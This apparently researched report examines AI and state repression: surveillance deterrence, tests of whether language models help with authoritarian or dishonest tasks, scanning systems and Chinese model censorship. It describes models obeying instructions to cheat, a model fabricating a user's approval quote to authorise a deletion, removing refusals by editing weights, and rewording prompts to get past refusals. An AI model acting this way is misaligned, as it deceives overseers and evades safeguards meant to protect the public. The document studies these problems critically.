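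A government may not mind punishing the 10,000 innocent people the software flags, especially if it wants everyone to be afraid. Someone deciding whether to organise a protest has a 99 per cent chance of being flagged if she goes ahead and a 1 per cent chance if she stays quiet. That difference deters her, and it does not depend on how many other people are threats. A system can therefore be wrong about 999 of every 1,000 people it flags and still be a powerful deterrent, as long as the government punishes everyone flagged.

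Imprisoning 10,000 people would be extremely expensive, but sending them texts like Iran's headscarf warnings would cost almost nothing. A government can tolerate false positives more easily when the penalty is cheap, and automation has made several penalties cheap.

Errors weaken deterrence once they become common enough. If the government punished 40 per cent of quiet citizens and 60 per cent of organisers, staying quiet would offer little protection. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that people learn from false positives that obedience does not keep them safe.

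They also argue that much of the fear comes from an exaggerated belief that the state can see everything, and that people who censor themselves because of it may stop once they have watched the system fail. They cite research showing that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But that research concerns people who can choose whether to follow a computer's advice. Someone whose phone shows a false red code cannot board the train, even if they distrust the software.

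### What backlash costs a government

False positives can also create opponents. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2022) used secret police records from Communist Poland and found that communities with secret police officers held more protests, although they committed less sabotage. Its statistical method was intended to rule out the possibility that the police had gone where people were already rebellious. Hager and Krakowski (2024) later corrected three errors in the article.

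The Polish result may not apply to cameras and software. It concerns human officers, and the students in Xu's study resented human informers much more than digital monitoring. An automated system might discourage protest just as well while making fewer people angry.

Chinese citizens become slightly less supportive of surveillance when they learn that officials have used it against critics. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed 2,133 internet users in the spring of 2023. Everyone read about the benefits of surveillance, such as catching criminals. Some also read examples of the state using it against critics, including ones involving health codes and bank customers. On a four-point scale, this lowered support for cameras in public places by about 0.1 and for analysing people's smartphone use by about 0.2.

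Public cameras were still popular. Support for them averaged about 3.35 out of 4, compared with about 2.2 for smartphone analysis, in which software reads people's messages. A government that relies on street cameras may face less resistance than one that searches phones. But Chen and Zhan measured opinions in an anonymous survey, and few people who dislike a policy protest against it.

China's protests of November 2022 are stronger evidence that backlash can harm a government. After nearly three years of strict Covid controls, demonstrations broke out in several cities, and on 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the start of the pandemic. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people rebel and then abruptly loosens it.

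However, the protesters were angry about the lockdowns themselves as well as wrongly assigned health codes, and the controls had strained the economy. The government later detained or pressured some of the participants. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, and the government gave way on health policy, but it kept political control.

Surveillance can also help opponents act together. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* develops a mathematical model in which people expect a well-informed government to repress more, which can frighten them into silence. But if they also have access to public information, surveillance can give them a chance to coordinate, and dissent may grow. The model helps explain why studies of different places can reach opposite conclusions, though it does not show which effect is more common.

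### What remains unmeasured

Researchers cannot count the protests that a government prevents. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses this problem by comparing security alerts that warned of protests with what then happened. In its model, a government that prevents protests also makes them harder to predict, so a poor match between warnings and events can be a sign of prevention. This method estimates how much protest a government prevents, but does not show whether it used cameras, informers or roadblocks.

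Long-run effects are largely unknown. Xu's data do not show why the rise in political prisoners had disappeared by 2017. The unrest data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, before governments had access to language models that could read messages at scale. Strong results for facial recognition do not show how well automated reading would work. Surveillance that deters people for five years might stop deterring them once a generation has grown up with it and learned its weak points, or it might work better on people who have never known anything else.

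Counts of street protests also do not show whether dissent has moved elsewhere. People who stop marching may turn to private chats, work more slowly, leave the country or give up on politics. These outcomes have very different consequences for a government, but they all appear in the data as fewer protests. The best evidence of private dissent would be people's private messages, which the authorities may have but independent researchers can rarely obtain.

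There is even less evidence from democracies. Jon Penney studied how people used Wikipedia after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American government surveillance in 2013. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, part of his book on the subject, he says he found clear evidence that the revelations had deterred tens of millions of people, perhaps more, from looking things up there. But looking something up is not dissent, and interest in a topic can fall for other reasons after a major news story. The study also measured a reaction to news about existing surveillance, so it cannot show what happens when a democracy installs a new system.

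Schneier and Penney (2026), in *Chilling Effects*, cite the protests in Minnesota and the No Kings rallies as examples of Americans resisting pressure to keep quiet. They argue that such resistance would have to become normal to overcome chilling effects in the long run. Large crowds show that surveillance has not frightened everyone, but nobody knows how many more people would have come had there been no surveillance.

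Fear of being watched is also hard to separate from fear of being punished. Michael Khalili, for example, kept observing immigration agents in Minneapolis after they had photographed him, but stopped once prosecutors charged other activists.

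## Will AI models carry out repressive orders?

On the night South Korea's president declared martial law, troops reached parliament late partly because a colonel kept asking what their helicopters were for. Most of the software in the other cases could not cause such a delay. A face-matching program, for example, runs whatever search its operator enters. But developers train language models to refuse some requests, and a government that wants to replace reluctant staff with models has to account for those refusals.

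### What a model adds to older tools

Most enforcement tools handle one or two steps in enforcement. In Tbilisi, cameras captured faces and Polyface found the names, but police still imposed the fines. A language model can handle several steps, because it can judge whether a loosely worded rule applies to ordinary writing and then act on that judgment through other software.

Suppose a city forbids posts that "incite disorder". A keyword filter for "riot" will flag a review that calls a comedian a riot, and miss a message that reads only "the fountain at six, bring candles". A model that has processed the group's earlier messages can classify the message about the fountain as a call to gather. It can then search a register for the sender, write a notice that quotes the message and the rule, and reply to the sender's appeal. Previously, a clerk, an officer and a lawyer might each have done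 one of these jobs, and any of them could have dropped the case.

Officials have always had to decide what counts as disorder, and their decisions have varied from town to town. If a single model makes those decisions, whoever writes its instructions can change what counts as disorder across the whole country in an afternoon. It took five people to impose the red codes in Zhengzhou. One sentence added to a model's instructions could have a similar effect, though it would also leave a written order that an investigator could find.

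### Instructions to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models respond to dishonest instructions. The researchers asked 390 participants to write instructions for reporting die rolls. Each report paid one US cent per point, so participants could profit by asking for a six every time. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people, who had a financial reason to comply, and to four language models: GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Llama 3.3 from Meta.

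People and models almost always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat fully, Llama complied 79 per cent of the time and the other three models 98 per cent. A second experiment replaced the dice with income declarations, and a 35 per cent tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross. Across the two experiments, people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. The models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the dice experiment.

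The researchers also tried adding warnings: a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting dice is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They put each one either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. Any of these warnings mostly stopped GPT-4 from cheating. In the dice task, the other three models mostly kept cheating unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's message. That would help little in a repressive agency, because the person writing the message is the one who wants the cheating.

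People also gave more dishonest orders when they could leave the details to the machine. In separate experiments with simple algorithms, about 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported dice rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll. When they could turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A minister who would hesitate to order fines for union organisers might find it easier to tell software to reduce disturbances before an election.

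Cheating for a few cents is far less serious than persecuting someone, and the people recruited online had no career to lose by refusing, unlike American tax officials in the early 1970s, who seldom refused. All four models also date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem has not disappeared in newer ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists assisting fraud among the failures found in recent models working as autonomous agents.

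### Tests on surveillance and seizures of power

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models of March 2026 on 138 scenarios inspired by historical authoritarian methods. He used other models to judge whether the tested models refused or meaningfully resisted. When he made the requests openly, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. DeepSeek, for example, designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that penalised people for joining unauthorised protests.

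The differences almost vanished when Hall asked for small changes to existing code. He had written the surrounding code so that its authoritarian purpose was plain, yet all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 refused outright to build a system for identifying protest organisers by their faces, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database and improved a system that flagged criticism of government officials. In one of the few refusals, Opus 4.6 would not improve code for finding political dissidents.

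The coding results matter more for repurposing than the results for direct requests. An agency that turns an existing system against dissent usually needs someone to add a column to a database, widen a search or speed up a program, rather than build a new system. These tasks look like the routine work that models do.

A test of ChatGPT found much more compliance, even with plain requests. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) entered 55 surveillance requests into the public website between March and May 2026 and received substantive help with 33. One reply described how to power a covert listening network in an apartment and send out its data. Some replies began with a refusal but then gave the instructions anyway.

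The two tests used different kinds of requests, which probably explains much of the gap. Hall's direct requests stated a repressive aim, while Hussain's included tasks that could be ordinary engineering, such as recognising faces across several cameras. Hussain also chose the requests to show what ChatGPT could produce, so 33 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often it helps with surveillance in general. Both sets of results are consistent with the models responding mainly to the stated purpose, which an official can leave out.

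Academics do much of this testing. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US government's agreements to test models before release cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Hall reported in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic had begun to train and test its models on his scenarios. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post from Live in the Future, describes a later round of tests on 20 models, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 91 per cent of requests and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none. Claude's score may be partly due to training on Hall's scenarios, and Hall wants new ones that developers have not seen.

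*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, on requests to gain power or take it away. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user gained power and nobody lost any, 14.5 per cent of those in which someone else lost power and the user gained nothing, and 23.6 per cent of those in which the user took power from someone else. For this last kind of request, refusals rose from 13.8 per cent when the loser was one person to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society, so the models still helped with most attempts to take power from a society.

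A higher refusal rate would not always be better, since Martorell and colleagues count an employee who wants the boss's job as seeking to take power. They also switched off the reasoning that many models do before answering, so the same models might behave differently in normal use. Models that refused many of these requests also tended to refuse unrelated sensitive ones, which suggests general caution more than an understanding of politics.

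In an automated enforcement chain, the instructions may come from another AI system instead of an official. Martorell and colleagues found that the odds of refusal roughly doubled when the request to shift power came from an AI agent. This would slow a chain of models only if each model could tell that its instructions came from an AI, and whoever builds the chain can hide that.

Models are also poor at checking authority. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says that Mythos went along with misuse and unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Opus 5. In one case at Anthropic, Fable needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion that would free up computing power, and it supplied as approval a quotation the user had never written. Such workarounds occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs Anthropic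 monitored. But an agency that requires an officer to approve each penalty needs to make sure the model cannot fill in the approval itself.

### Users whom OpenAI banned

Companies that run models on their own computers can see what users ask for, and some publish what they find. Hussain recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool meant to find human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. They also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. OpenAI's investigators thought the tool itself probably ran on Llama, Meta's downloadable model, so banning the accounts would not have shut it down.

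In October 2025 OpenAI said that another user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. China's Golden Shield system had long done something similar, alerting police when petitioners travelled to Beijing. OpenAI could see the user's request but not whether anyone built the proposed system.

These reports are good evidence that people working on state surveillance use commercial models for routine help. They are much weaker evidence of how common this is, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and outsiders cannot inspect the accounts. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so it loses little revenue by banning Chinese users. It would find it much harder to publish a report about a paying police force in the United States.

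Bans also come after models have given some help. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on claims from more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states and found that most would help with such operations at least some of the time. Some models invented details that made a false claim more harmful.

### Rules for refusing

Anthropic has written a refusal of this kind into the constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. In it, the company asks Claude not to help any person or small group, including Anthropic itself, to concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic argues that seizures of power have always needed "many hands", and that Claude should be willing to refuse as a soldier or official might. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained the power through a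 fair process, whether they are acting openly, and whether courts, elections and the press can still check their power.

The constitution also contains a firm rule against helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, but few repressive orders fall under it. Fining a teacher in Georgia 73 times for standing in a road does not amount to seizing that kind of control, so Claude would have to use its judgement if asked to write one of those fines. If an agency gave Claude one case at a time, Claude would have no sign of the other 72.

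Another proposal relies on the law instead of a company's principles. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, particularly when those agents work for a government. They call an agent that would break the law for its boss an "AI henchman". Under their proposal, legislators would set the limits, and anyone could look them up.

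A law-following model would have helped in Zhengzhou, where the red codes broke the rules, but it would not have helped Gota Chanturia, the teacher with 73 fines, because Georgia's parliament had set the penalty and the courts confirmed it. The Canadian bank freezes are a harder case because the banks had a published government order, and the courts have still not finally settled whether it was lawful. A model asked to freeze the accounts would have had to follow the order or predict the outcome of years of litigation.

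The model also needs an interpretation of the law. If it accepts the one given by the government's lawyers, the government can authorise almost anything by having them write a memo. If it interprets the law itself, software overrules officials on questions that judges disagree about. Refusing only clear violations reduces both problems, but many of the acts in the Georgian and Hungarian cases did not clearly violate national law.

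*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers a more extreme danger, a coup carried out with the help of AI. It argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, or that someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model that others would later rely on. A small group might also keep the most capable models to itself. The report recommends rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities so that no leader has a monopoly.

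No one has carried out such a coup, and Martorell and colleagues describe the research on people using AI to seek power as largely theoretical. But the report points out that any plan that relies on the model's own refusals has a weakness, because someone controls the model. Anthropic's system card mentions "helpful-only" versions, which exist during training and have no safeguards. Hall argues that a lab's chief executive or a powerful official can always get round a model's limits, so rules must bind those people too.

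### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the government's use of its Claude models. The department had used Claude since 2024. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

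In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued in a public statement that the law had not kept up with AI. He wrote that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

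The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a company setting the limits. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government. Hegseth, whom Hall quotes, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over how the military operates. Soon after the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

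On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. He had issued designations under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one of the designations in March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). In August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

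The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which declined in April to suspend the second designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the contract allowed, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

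The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

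In the September ruling, the majority accepted that a model could be a security risk merely because it might hold back on authorised work. If that reasoning stands, any developer, not just Anthropic, would give the government a reason to buy from someone else by training its models to refuse repressive requests.

### Should a company be able to say no?

Writing for a think tank founded by former Trump officials, Thayer (2026) makes the case against Anthropic in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical technology. Voters can remove a president, but they have no vote on Anthropic's board or on what the company trains Claude to refuse.

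Hall argues that a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" might come from a city trying to improve its services or from one building a tool of repression. A model often cannot tell which, and if it refuses everything that could be misused, it becomes useless for ordinary government work. He thinks models should be much better at recognising what they are helping to build, and that democratic institutions should decide what models do with that knowledge.

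The objection is strongest against hidden or unpredictable refusals. An army cannot plan around software that may stop working halfway through an operation, and a company that can add one secret limit could add others for its own benefit. The objection is weaker when the company states its limits in a contract before the work begins. The government can then reject the contract, as it did with Anthropic, and no private company has overruled it.

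However, that answer shows how little one company's refusal protects the public. If the government can easily go to a competitor, the surveillance may happen anyway. If every capable supplier imposes the same limit, they could stop a programme, but then a few unelected executives would have the veto that Hegseth described. A law passed by Congress against mass surveillance would bind every supplier and have the legitimacy that a contract term lacks. Legislation would not help people in countries where the legislature supports the repression.

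### Models that anyone can alter

A government can avoid the argument with suppliers by using an open-weight model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, publish them. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model themselves, and the developer cannot see their requests, ban them or take the model back.

The buyer can also remove a model's refusals. One way is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. Another is to edit its weights directly, without further training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models, comparing each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. In each they found one pattern that largely controlled refusal. When they edited the weights to suppress it, the models answered harmful requests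 and kept most of their other abilities.

Where a developer puts a restriction affects how long it lasts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that limits in the company's online service do not apply to a downloaded copy, while limits in the weights are copied with the model. Limits in the weights can include political restrictions a government wanted and refusals meant to protect people from a government. Someone with the skill and motive can remove either kind.

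Refusals by the big companies can still make repression harder. They can keep a government from using the most capable models, and they force it to find its own computers and engineers, any of whom might object or talk to a reporter. But a government doesn't need the best model to sort posts by whether they criticise a governor. Once an agency has a working copy of a model, the developer's later policy changes can't affect it.

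Restricting open-weight models would also harm dissidents. Activists can run these models on their own computers to translate testimony or search leaked documents without sending the material to a company that might keep a record or receive a demand from the police.

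## Can safety filters and monitoring be turned on lawful speech?

Unlike activists who run models on their own computers, most people use services that check what they write and share. These services block threats and images of child abuse, and some report dangerous users to the police. The checks protect people, but the software behind them usually works the same way whatever its operators set it to find.

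### A filter that learns from labels

Suppose a company wants to find threats among its users' messages. Staff label several thousand old messages as "threat" or "harmless". Software learns from these examples to give each word a weight based on how strongly it suggests a threat. It then adds up the weights in each new message and flags any that total 3 or more.

Now suppose an official gives the same software messages labelled "criticism" or "harmless". It learns different weights, as in this table of invented numbers:

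| Word | Weight learned from threats | Weight learned from criticism |
|---|---|---|
| burn | 3 | 0 |
| tonight | 1 | 0 |
| governor | 0 | 1 |
| corrupt | 0 | 3 |

With the first set of weights, "I'll burn your house down tonight" scores 4 and "The governor is corrupt" scores 0. With the second set, the scores are reversed. The code is the same in both cases, so an auditor who read only the code would find nothing political in it. She would need to see the labels or test the finished filter on sample messages.

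Real filters are more complicated, but many also learn from labelled examples. Software that looks for known pictures is even easier to redirect. It reduces each picture to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of banned pictures. The operator can ban another picture just by adding its hash to the list.

China has already used a protective filter for political ends. In 2009 the government ordered that every new PC include Green Dam, software it advertised as a pornography filter. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Green Dam also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. If those phrases were on the list from the start, the software was built for repression and presented as child protection, rather than repurposed later.

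### Apple's plan to scan photos

Companies have long searched their own servers for known images of child abuse. Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in a single year, according to Abelson and colleagues. But companies cannot search end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

In client-side scanning, the phone itself checks pictures. Levy and Robinson (2022) made the case for such techniques in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*. They accepted that determined offenders would evade the scans, but thought scanning could still detect less careful offenders and help dissuade them from going on to worse crimes.

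Apple proposed the first detailed design in August 2021. An iPhone would compare photos bound for iCloud, Apple's online storage service, with an encrypted list of hashes. Apple would learn nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Its servers could then open low-resolution copies of the matching photos and check them with a second hash. An employee would look at the copies before Apple reported anyone. Apple would add a hash to the list only if child protection organisations in two separate jurisdictions had supplied it.

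Abelson and colleagues, a group of 14 security experts, objected that someone could change the list without the public noticing. Possessing the original images is a crime in many countries, so outsiders cannot easily check what the hashes represent. A government could order Apple or the organisations to add a picture. It could also trick the organisations by altering a real abuse image until its hash matched that of, for example, a photograph of the Tiananmen protests. The organisations would see only an abuse image and approve it, and phones would then flag the protest photograph. This was a realistic worry, because people had created different pictures with matching hashes within 48 hours of code for Apple's hash function being published.

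Apple had tried to head off such worries in August by saying that outsiders could audit the list. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) describes Apple's promise to publish a "root hash", a single number calculated from the whole list, for each version of its software. Changing any entry would change the number, so users could check that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. Levy and Robinson suggested a similar technique. Apple also argued, as quoted by 9to5Mac, that a picture secretly added to the list would have no effect unless someone also told Apple's reviewers to flag it and coerced them into doing so.

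The root hash is a good defence against a secret list for one country or person, but it cannot show that the list contains only abuse images, since a list that included a protest photograph would have a root hash too. The human reviewers are a better defence against the Tiananmen trick, because they would see a protest and reject the match. That protection lasts only as long as Apple can resist pressure, and Abelson and colleagues point out that Apple had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company. They also ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus, which are separate jurisdictions, submitted the same hashes.

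Governments could give independent auditors legal permission to view the images, as they already do for the organisations that compile the lists. The auditors would have to repeat the check with every update. Apple delayed the system's launch after researchers published attacks on the hash function, and abandoned the plan in December 2022. Because the system never ran, the fear that it would be used against dissent was never tested.

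### Where the EU proposal stands

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law, which opponents call Chat Control, that could have required companies to scan encrypted messages for child abuse. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, approved a version in November 2025 that dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) said it would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

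By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). So the EU is not currently on course to require anything like Apple's system. A temporary regulation still lets companies choose to scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028.

The dispute is about what will replace that regulation. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wants companies to scan only the messages of particular users, with a judge's permission, and that the Council and the Commission disagree. National ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate on 2 December, before another round of talks on 8 December. Nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight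 Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026), a post by Patrick Breyer, who campaigns against the law.

Negotiators also disagree about whether companies may look for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Children would benefit if companies could detect abuse that nobody has yet reported. But companies cannot find new images by checking against a list of known ones, so they would need software that learns from labelled examples. Auditors could not check that software entry by entry, as they can a list.

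Critics have some reason to expect scanning to be extended to more kinds of content. In a 2020 resolution on encryption, EU governments named terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. Abelson and colleagues report that Europol, the EU's police agency, was using a list of about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. Scanning everyone's phone for those words would probably flag many hunters and novelists. These are signs of pressure to widen scanning, but not evidence that European officials have used it against dissent.

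### What Chinese models leave out

China openly requires political filtering in AI models. Its 2023 interim rules for generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity, as well as content that promotes terrorism, violence or obscenity. A developer can comply with all of these bans in the same way, by training the model to refuse requests for such content.

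Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to nine models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused far more often than the others, gave shorter answers and were less accurate, according to a summary in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). Pan and Xu attributed these differences to the 2023 rules and the enforcement campaigns that followed.

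Another possible explanation is that Chinese models lack the information because they learn from already censored text. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, suggests this is not the full explanation. It compared the model's answers with the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, and found that the answers often left out sensitive material that appeared in the reasoning.

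An omission is harder for a user to notice than a refusal. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, distinguishes "hard" censorship, where a model refuses, from "soft" censorship, where it evades the question. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models often evaded requests written in Chinese by referring users to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that describe pictures. They described some sensitive images in terms that matched the state's position instead of refusing.

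The models also restrict more than earlier research on Chinese censorship would suggest. A 2013 study of social media found that censors allowed much criticism of the government and mainly removed posts that could bring people together to act. Liu and colleagues found that models refused some criticism too. Developers may be overcautious because they could be penalized for what a model says but risk little when it refuses.

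These refusals were fairly easy to get around. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword the English requests that Chinese models had refused, and the models then answered the vast majority. A determined dissident could probably do the same, but a student with a casual question about 1989 has no reason to try.

Chinese AI models' refusals on political topics are the strongest evidence that governments can use safety techniques on political speech, because auditors can observe them directly. But the Chinese rules covered politics from the beginning, so the government did not take over a system built only to stop violence. A refusal also does not by itself identify or punish the user, which would require someone to read the conversation and pass it on.

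### From ChatGPT to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag worrying conversations and trained staff review them in context. The staff dismiss some cases, ban some users and send the most serious cases for closer investigation. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban, but the document mentions no way to appeal against being reported to the police.

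Violent incidents have pushed OpenAI towards reporting more. It described an earlier version of the policy when news outlets were covering cases such as a murder-suicide in Connecticut, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. Later, an attacker who had used ChatGPT killed several people, including students, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and chosen not to tell the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has yet tested the claims.

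OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests or which countries received them. One of the two cases the company cited involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and barred him from going near his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only his side of the conversation.

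If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. Monitoring can also expose repression. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes how a banned user's activity revealed a large covert influence campaign. The company linked the account to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement.

A threshold of imminent violence excludes ordinary criticism, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has referred anyone to the police for lawful political speech. But its criteria are deliberately flexible, and a user can meet them without mentioning a target, a method or a time. Suppose a man furious about immigration raids writes that he would like to see the minister's car on fire. A reviewer has to decide whether this is a plan or an outburst. If OpenAI lowers the threshold, more outbursts will reach the police, who may keep a record of them even if they never charge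 anyone.

OpenAI wrote the criteria for referrals and can lower the threshold itself. Courts could also push it to do so. If British Columbia wins its case, AI companies will have a strong reason to report doubtful cases, because a missed attack could cost them far more than an unnecessary referral. Legislators could also make reporting compulsory. The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) that the province's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. People who have lost children have good reason to want such a law, but a later government could add offences such as "extremism" to what companies must report.

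Governments can also demand conversations without waiting for a referral. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. Requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. These numbers are small for such a large service and do not show how many requests concerned politics.

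Some of OpenAI's new limits already affect lawful questions. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever a user's reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This may make attacks harder to copy, but if the limit covers massacres by soldiers, it will also affect journalists investigating them. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not promised to break down referrals by country. Outsiders would need that breakdown to notice a rise under a repressive government.

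### Who could switch off a chip?

Some proposals would put controls in the chips that run AI models. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. It would require a way to tell whether someone has diverted an exported chip. The options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

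Timing a chip's reply to a message from a server can show roughly where the chip is. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

The Commerce Department would choose among the options (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

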